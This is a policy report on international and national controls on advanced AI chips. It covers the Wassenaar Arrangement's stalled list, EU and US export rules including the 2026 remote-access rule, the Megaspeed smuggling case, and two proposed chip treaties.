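The list covers chipmaking machines better. It includes lithography equipment that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML's older immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they would need a licence under the list only if their smallest printable feature were 45 nanometres or less. The list calculates that size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a property of the lens. The best immersion machines have an aperture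 of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometres. That is just above the limit, so the list doesn't cover them, even though chipmakers can print much finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times.

Quantum computers have no entry.

### What Russia blocked

After the invasion of Ukraine, Spain proposed an entry for quantum computers, the Netherlands proposed entries for chipmaking equipment, and the United States proposed one for AI chips. None passed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* reports that the Arrangement agreed to no significant additions in 2023 or 2024. Members keep their negotiations confidential, so public accounts of the veto come from Western officials and analysts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), which updates the EU's own list, attributes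 the small number of changes across the export control regimes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

A comparison with the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, supports that explanation. That group also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member. Its latest round of changes tightened the control on machines that build DNA and RNA, lowering the threshold from chains of 1,500 bases to 500.

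Members still agree on some changes to the Wassenaar list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. It does not mention AI chips or quantum computers. Many of the changes loosened controls. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. Members evidently still agree on dropping goods that have become ordinary, which does Russia no harm. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and by 5 December the Arrangement had not announced a result.

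The three proposals might not have passed even without Russia. SIPRI points out that additions were often slow before the veto. The American proposal on AI chips would probably have been the hardest to agree on, because the United States had already imposed its own controls in October 2022, mainly against China. CSIS found that European governments were wary of controls aimed openly at China, and the 42 members also include India and Turkey.

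### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Governments that supported the blocked proposals began putting them into national law. Lawyers and officials use the term plurilateral controls for matching national controls that like-minded states adopt without the consent of the whole regime. France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Italy added quantum and semiconductor items in the first seven months of 2024. CSIS's timeline shows the United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanding their controls on three successive days in September.

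The American rule of 6 September 2024 gave other governments a reason to adopt matching controls. It covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing and the technology for a new type of transistor, and it required a licence for nearly every destination. AI chips stayed under separate US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. If Japan controls a type of quantum computer in the same way as the United States, for example, an American company can ship one to Japan without applying for a licence. Buyers in a country without the matching control have to wait while their suppliers apply.

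CSIS counted 24 controlled technologies and eleven eligible countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), but not every country was eligible for every technology. The arrangement makes trade easier within the group but does not require members to refuse the same buyers outside it.

National lists caused a particular problem in the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament briefing that found that more than half of member states used controls beyond the common list. As a partial remedy, EU law requires governments to submit their national lists to the Commission, which publishes them, and other member states may then require licences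 for the same items. Only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 compilation, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

Acting alone also left governments open to pressure. The Netherlands had cooperated with Washington to restrict ASML's sales to China, but in October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older kinds of machine that only ASML makes. The Commission argued that the lack of a common European position exposed individual states to such pressure.

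### How the EU got round the veto

The Commission could not simply add the blocked items to the EU's common list. Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows the Commission to amend the list only in line with treaties or with commitments that governments have accepted "as members of" the export-control regimes. The Commission maintained that, apart from cyber-surveillance items, the EU had no authority to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes.

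The member states solved this by making the commitments without waiting for the Arrangement. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November 2025, after a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The new entries, known as the 500 series, cover quantum computers, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, less than half that of an H100.

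The legal basis is ingenious but open to challenge. Cyprus is in the EU but not in the Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted a commitment as a Wassenaar member. An exporter that lost a sale might also argue that the 27 governments made promises only to one another, while Article 17 requires a commitment under the regime. The EU's institutions have shown no sign of doubt. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission asked to keep its power to amend the list for five more years.

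A second group of EU-only entries followed on 20 November 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) says they extend controls to some slower data-centre chips and to more of the equipment for making and inspecting chips. Quantum computers stay on the list, but the EU removed one broad control on the technology for developing and using them. EU sanctions also ban companies from selling the dual-use goods on the list to Russia, so each new entry automatically extends that ban to items Russia had tried to keep off the international list.

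These controls are spreading beyond the EU. The United Kingdom added entries to its own dual-use list in December 2025. Norway copies the EU list into its national regulation and, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), was expected to adopt the latest additions. South Korea began to control advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment on 1 September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes the Korean changes as updates adopted by the four export-control regimes. That is hard to reconcile with the Russian veto. Korea may instead have copied entries its partners had already put into national law.

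### Wassenaar minus one

American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to continue the Arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". A CSIS analysis judged expulsion unrealistic because the Arrangement has no procedure for it, and creating one would need Russia's vote. It considered a new regime possible, but many countries have written the Wassenaar lists into their laws and would have to change them. It therefore favoured keeping the Arrangement and extending the American licence exception to more countries with equivalent controls.

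Events since then have supported CSIS on the first two points. Russia is still a member, and SIPRI reports that proposals for an alternative regime have gained little support. The Arrangement also remains useful as a place to negotiate. Members discussed quantum computers and semiconductors there, failed to reach consensus, and later adopted the results of those discussions in their national lists, which helps explain why the lists resemble one another.

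CSIS relied too heavily on American leadership. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. The Trump administration has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. Europe and South Korea have kept adding controls, so the coalition does not depend entirely on Washington. But each government can loosen its controls alone, as the United States did for H200-class chips.

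SIPRI also objects to working outside the regimes because, it argues, controls aimed at a rival make the whole system look like a tool of economic competition. Wassenaar controls apply to a technology whoever the buyer is. China has responded to American controls with its own on critical minerals, many of them far outside the regimes' lists. The 500 series avoids part of this problem because its entries cover exports to any country outside the EU, although a standing authorisation makes sales to close partners such as Japan and the United States much easier.

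### What a treaty could borrow

The Arrangement's technical vocabulary is the most useful thing a chip treaty could take from it. Exporters and customs officers in dozens of countries already use its categories and definitions, including many in countries that never joined. Molnár calls its control lists a public good that any country may use. The secretariat publishes 25 sets of guidelines and best practices and holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. A treaty body could also copy the Experts Group by asking specialists from each party to review thresholds every year before governments vote on them.

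The treaty would be making a mistake if it referred directly to the Wassenaar list, as some national laws do. Any change to the controls would then depend on Russia's consent, and AI computers would fall under a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. The drafters could copy the list's categories without adopting its amendment procedure.

The Arrangement does not provide the other parts a treaty would need. It deals with exports and has no rules on how many chips a state may make or hold, or on what it computes with them. It has no inspectors to count chips, and members do not have to refuse a sale that another member considers dangerous. China is not a member. SIPRI suggests that members review China's old application to join, which might encourage China to bring its controls closer to the common lists. If China joined under the present rules, it would also gain the same power to block new entries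 that Russia has.

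## How do US chip controls work, and what have they achieved?

The United States has the most detailed controls on AI chips, and they are based only on national law. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send leading chips to China. Chinese companies have still gained access to large numbers of these chips, some through smuggling and some by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals.

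### How an exporter knows whether it needs a licence

An exporter first classifies the product under US export law, which assigns the number 3A090 to advanced chips and 4A090 to computers containing them. A chip is in the top category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. Some slower chips also qualify because they have high performance for their size. A product with a different number, such as encryption equipment, gets the suffix ".z" if it contains a controlled chip.

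Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, but not to Japan, Brazil or most of Europe.

A sale can also require a licence because of who the buyer is. The US government's Entity List names companies that can't receive American goods without one. Since November 2023, advanced chips have also needed a licence, wherever they are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and groups them with Macau as "restricted countries".

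The last test is the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a restricted country. BIS guidance applies this to cloud companies that train AI models for such users. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the rule by not asking how the chips will be used.

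These tests apply only to goods under US jurisdiction, which include American products anywhere and everything leaving the United States. Foreign products are also covered if they have at least 25% American content, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The foreign direct product rules add goods made abroad with American technology, such as the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million under these rules for sending foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

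The tests can lead to different results for the same data centre. Suppose a supplier sold H100s to a data centre in Malaysia in early 2026. A Malaysian company could buy them without a licence, but a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. The law was less clear if the Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. BIS now says that the sale needed a licence even then if the customer was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past arrangements contestable. Nothing clearly prevented the Chinese customer from renting less than half of the computing power.

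### From China to the whole world, and back

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* notes that most export controls since the Cold War had been multilateral and had targeted weapons or closely related goods. The new rules came from one government, targeted one country and covered ordinary commercial products. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had explained the aim shortly before. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

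Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below the limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the technical test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop goods reaching China through third countries. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, which Chinese chip designers need for their own processors.

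The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licensing to the whole world. It gave each middle-tier country a quota of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The 50,000-chip cap comes from this quota, at 15,840 TPP per chip (790,000,000 / 15,840 = 49,874). The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, complained that the quotas would cover mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how buyers used them. SIA represents companies that wanted to sell more chips, but the government came to share some of its concerns. When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it cited the burden on companies and the diplomatic damage of giving partners "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*.

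A draft from March 2026 would have brought back worldwide licensing. The rule BIS issued in November used narrower controls instead.

A treaty could also use country quotas, but its members would have to negotiate them and would probably have to guarantee each country a minimum supply as well as set a maximum.

### Changing terms for China

American policy on direct sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a slower chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it let sales resume. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, and BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January 2026.

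The H200's memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second is below the limit of 6,500 that BIS (2026) set for the easier terms. The Chinese buyer must also have procedures for screening its customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that these terms apply only to chips exported from the United States. Officials still start from the presumption that they will deny a license if the same chip would go to China from a third country. On the day the policy changed, Trump also imposed a 25% duty on such chips made abroad that pass through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the American government can now collect this duty on sales it used to refuse on security grounds.

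Rules on Chinese companies' subsidiaries have been just as unstable. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, after the United States and China reached a trade truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change for a year. BIS later prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*.

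Confusion about which rules still applied may have helped some Chinese buyers. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force. BIS (2026) had to remind exporters of this on 31 May, after questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). A treaty could reduce such confusion by keeping each existing limit in force until the parties adopt its replacement.

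### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could rent them in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows it will give a company from a restricted country a "significant volume" of computing power. (The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined rating of the chips to which the data centre gives access:

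12,000,000 / 15,840 = about 758 H100s

Those chips would cost roughly $23 million at 2025 prices. Running at half their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft treaty would allow, in about a month. The threshold is about 47 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Fewer chips are needed to reach 12 million TPP if they are newer, about 200 for Nvidia's GB300s if the calculation uses their 4-bit speed. WilmerHale considers the threshold low because the Diffusion Rule would have treated orders more than twice as large as small enough to export without a licence.

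An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. If it connected the chips over the internet for one training run, BIS could argue that the data centres had become linked, but each operator might know only about the chips it had rented out.

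The rule also covers rentals on behalf of another company. A supplier needs a licence if, for example, the data centre's customer is a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one. According to Katten, the rule can also apply to a customer that only provides models to a company from a restricted country. That could affect ordinary AI services as well as disguised rentals, depending on how BIS applies the rule.

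A supplier that needs a licence has a fair chance of getting one, since BIS reviews these applications case by case. But it generally presumes denial for direct sales to restricted countries, except for the slower chips it may approve for China and Macau. The criteria for a decision are still unclear.

The United States took four years to write a rule on renting the chips it had barred China from buying. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the bill to extend BIS's powers to cloud computing (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A treaty could avoid this delay by defining access to computing power as a form of transfer from the start.

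### Checking the customers

Private companies do most of the work of applying the controls. Before shipping chips, a supplier is expected to get records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

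The controls still apply after the chips are delivered. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that the recipient will need permission from BIS to later give a restricted-country company access above the threshold. Whoever owns, operates or transfers the chips must then apply for that permission, even if they had no part in the original purchase. American companies' data centres abroad have no general exemption.

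The system gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, but the answers come mainly from data centres that want to buy chips. A Chinese customer could rent chips through a company whose real owner is hard to identify. BIS can investigate, and it can refuse future exports to a data centre that lied, but the rule gives it no right to inspect a building in another country. A treaty could require each government to collect the same customer records and let inspectors compare them with the chips on site. That would also reduce duplicate checks, since several suppliers may now have to check the same data centre separately.

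### The deadline, the exception and five more countries

Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold before the rule was published must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". It is unclear from the wording what existing operators would be violating, since many received their chips lawfully. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the specific prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also leaves unclear what happens to a data centre that applies on time but has no decision by the deadline.

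The main exception is for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content. A Chinese online retailer could keep renting chips to recommend clothes to shoppers, as long as the system does nothing else and generates no text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out. The exception is uncertain, because Katten found an introductory passage in the rule under which such services need a licence after 90 days.

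Like any limit on use, the exception is hard to check from outside. If a company used its chips to recommend clothes in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, its filing to BIS would not reveal the training.

The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month what they shipped, how much, where and to whom. When assessing applications, BIS will consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review.

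The United Arab Emirates received very different treatment. In July 2026 BIS allowed its government and certain approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. It cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its promise to prevent diversion and its commitment to invest in American data centres. Most other exports to the Emirates need a licence, which officials grant by default. Any of BIS's reasons may be a sound basis for American policy, but if a treaty rewarded investment in one member's data centres, it would be hard to persuade the other members that its limits were about safety.

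BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in its licensing system, which gives the five countries a reason to tighten their own controls. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures are close to the declarations a chip treaty would need. Malaysia would have a better reason to share them with inspectors if every treaty member had to make similar disclosures.

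### The Megaspeed case

The new rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds and rents out data centres. The Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created Megaspeed in 2023. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Two billion dollars would buy up to about 65,000 H100s at the 2025 price.

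American investigators opened a case in 2024, and that September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed could ship it elsewhere as soon as the inspection ended. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive proof.

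In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June, and American agents made another check with Singapore's police. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed still received large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

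By then the Justice Department had taken over the investigation from BIS. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel had asked to meet the BIS investigators, some of whom feared that the contact could compromise their work. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its inquiry. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* relates these events from the New York Times, whose report did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision. Other American agencies proposed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have restricted its purchases, but the Commerce Department did not act.

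The case drew public attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. On 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the criminal investigation, and BIS released the rule on remote access. The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (Khaleej Times, 2026). BIS (2026) said its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

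Nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company denies breaking the law. NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reported that Singapore's police found too little evidence of an offence in Megaspeed's statements about server purchases, but are still investigating the company and six people. Part of Megaspeed's business may have been legal. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them remotely, an inspector could have found every chip in the right place.

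The Megaspeed case shows why one inspection is not enough. Inspectors need to record chips' serial numbers, return at short notice and check who is using the machines. They also need a way to stop deliveries while they investigate. A treaty could let its inspectorate suspend shipments to a suspect buyer for a fixed period, with a right of appeal. That would protect an investigation from a seller's influence over its own government, but the governments on the treaty's council could still interfere.

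### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia GPUs reached China through 2025, as cited in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was less certain, ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

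Epoch's range equals 4% to 20% of the roughly 8.1 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in the world by then, though it may also include older chips. Four or five buyers the size of Megaspeed could account for the low end. If smuggling is that concentrated, inspectors could find much of it by watching a few large purchases, but thousands of small shipments would be much harder to catch.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed models published by four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. He concluded that their newest models were built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. A model's weights start as random numbers, and he argues that their pattern depends on the type of GPU that generated them and leaves traces after training. If the method is right, it identifies the type of chip but not its location, so a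 Chinese company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into Shanghai.

Prosecutors have found only part of the illegal trade. American authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations involving what they describe as billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The cases take years. The equipment maker Applied Materials sent about $126 million of chipmaking machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022, but BIS did not announce the penalty until February 2026. The company was fined $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. A fine that size may deter a large American company, but it did not recover the machines, and a shell company can disappear before it is fined.

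Renting is harder to count than smuggling because most of it was legal and no chip had to enter China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, one participant estimated that Malaysia would add three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. The figure includes planned buildings and ordinary computing, so it is a better measure of the market's growth than of China's use of AI chips.

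The November rule could affect A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers, reportedly for a Chinese technology company. Even $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, more than four times the threshold. A201's suppliers would probably need licences both because of the Chinese customer and because the chips are going to Malaysia. BIS's decisions on such applications will show how far it means to restrict renting.

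### How far behind are the chips China may buy?

The controls also limit the quality of the chips that China can buy openly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that under the earlier rules the best controlled chip was 23.6 times as fast as those China could buy, and that the recent change in policy could cut the gap to 3.54 times.

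The study found that 16-bit performance had doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a 23.6-fold gap equals about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap about two years and seven months. The decision to consider selling H200-class chips therefore gave up most of the lead the controls had created in individual chip quality.

Even the smaller gap may overstate the disadvantage for training. The study's ratios are close to the GB300's advantage in TPP over the H200 (3.8 times) and the H20 (about 25 times). But the GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for training, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200. A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, networking and money. The number of H200s that BIS approves may therefore matter more than the speed of each one.

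### Do the controls help China's own chipmakers?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's low chip output, which the Institute for Progress put at 1–2% of American output for 2026. Smuggling also suggests that Chinese developers still want American hardware enough to take legal risks and pay middlemen. They would have little reason to hide Nvidia servers behind companies in Singapore if Huawei could supply equally good chips in large numbers.

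Critics reply that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to adapt their software to Chinese chips, and their money pays for the next generation of those chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar argument when the agency opened the way for H200 sales, predicting that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In May 2025 the agency had also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning suggests that US officials expected Huawei to find customers.

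China's effort to replace foreign chips predates the controls, though they may have accelerated it. In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a plan to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. It is therefore hard to know how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls.

Blocking sales of Nvidia's chips to China raises demand for Huawei's, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can get from its factories. While the equipment controls hold, Huawei cannot meet all the extra demand, and selling H200s to China would mainly add to China's supply of computing power. If Chinese companies learn to make the equipment, or keep obtaining it through routes like the one in the Applied Materials case, the critics' argument becomes much stronger.

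A treaty that only restricted exports to China would have the same effect on Chinese production as the American controls, and China would have no reason to sign it. If China joined, the treaty would have to count the chips China makes as well as those it buys. China would then gain less from building extra factories, because their output would fall under the same limits.

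## Which chip treaties have been proposed?

Researchers and campaign groups have published several designs for international control of AI chips. Two cover hardware in the most detail. The Secure Chips Agreement would let a country buy the best chips if it regulates AI development to an agreed standard. The MIRI draft would put nearly all AI chips under inspection and stop everyone from training more powerful models. Neither is in force, and Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

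### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four linked institutions. Each country would first regulate the largest training runs on its territory. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn these national rules into common safeguards and check that countries follow them. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate with the agency, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for the IAEA. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build the most advanced AI.

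The agreement's central rule closely follows Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to a country unless the agency had found that the country complied with the safeguards. A country that did not comply could fix its rules and apply again. Members would also have to follow the safeguards at home and keep track of their own chips.

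The safeguards would develop from national rules on frontier AI. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, protect the model against theft, and let independent experts test it. Regulators might later require approval before the run starts. Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise over time. A developer that satisfied the regulator could still train a model above it.

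Few chips would fall under the agreement. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Few countries would have to join at the start. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the main steps in production. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list.

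The main incentive is access to new chips, because AI chips age quickly. A developer has to buy each new generation to keep up with its competitors, so members could withhold chips that a country will soon need. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a country cut off for three years would own chips about a quarter as fast as the newest ones.

That would hurt a company competing to build the best model. It would have less effect on a government that wanted one particular dangerous capability, because its old chips would run as fast as ever and better algorithms would let it do more with them.

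Producers would also need a reason to turn customers away. Belfield argues that they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules. Its models could endanger other countries, and its companies would undercut competitors that had to pay for safety tests. This argument assumes that the producers have already adopted strict rules, since otherwise the haven's companies would have little cost advantage over theirs.

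### Four phases

Belfield would build the agreement gradually from existing export controls. In the first phase, each top chip would get a unique identifier, and companies would report its transfers, from manufacture to destruction, to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Governments would also exchange summary information about large data centres and cloud computing jobs.

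A registry of this kind would have recorded Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, but it might not have shown where the chips went next. The second phase addresses that problem with a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to answer for it. Inspectors would audit suppliers and data centres at random. Belfield thinks these audits would probably catch serious diversion, because a buyer would have to divert many chips for a frontier training run.

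In the third phase, members would require security features in new chips. Some features would confirm a chip's location, and others would disable the chip if an outside party stopped renewing its permission. Chips with limits on how fast they can exchange data would be hard to combine into a large cluster, so members might sell them to countries that could not receive ordinary ones.

The refusal to supply countries outside the agency's system comes only in the fourth phase. Until then, the measures would mainly help the United States and its allies enforce the controls they already have. Belfield presents this as an advantage, because governments could take the early steps now and decide about the treaty later. But they could also stop after the third phase, with a better-enforced embargo and still no way for the countries under it to earn access.

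### The objections Belfield concedes

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage countries to smuggle chips, make their own, or find ways to train models with fewer. He replied in 2024 that export controls already create these incentives and that smuggling was relatively small. The claim about smuggling has become harder to defend, because even at the low end of Epoch AI's later estimate, the chips smuggled into China would fill several very large clusters.

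The agreement could also look unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to many states without nuclear weapons. Belfield expects that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access to chips until they had suitable regulation. The Emirates have since obtained easier terms directly from the United States. An international certificate would at least give other importers a published standard to meet, if the producers stopped making separate deals.

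China might see the agreement as another hostile measure. Belfield answers that the 2024 controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas the agreement would offer a way to regain access. That offer would now be less attractive, because the United States is already considering selling China H200-class chips without such safeguards. Another difficulty is that China would probably have to seek approval from a body run by its rivals, since Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China.

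The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues instead want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, the draft would stop progress well before that point.

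The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and could add others by agreement. The council would make all decisions by consensus. An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, maintain the technical rules and keep the records. The council would appoint the agency's director-general for four years, and each council member could veto the agency's decisions. Council members would fund the regular budget.

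Under this structure, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training or the size of cluster that owners have to declare in an emergency, far faster than a technical change under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Other countries would have little control over the rules. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the council agreed. India or France could therefore join the agreement and later be bound by duties that the United States and China had written without its consent.

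The vetoes would also let China and the United States each block inspections of suspected sites on their own territory, because a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the vetoes by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and giving them all of the agency's information.

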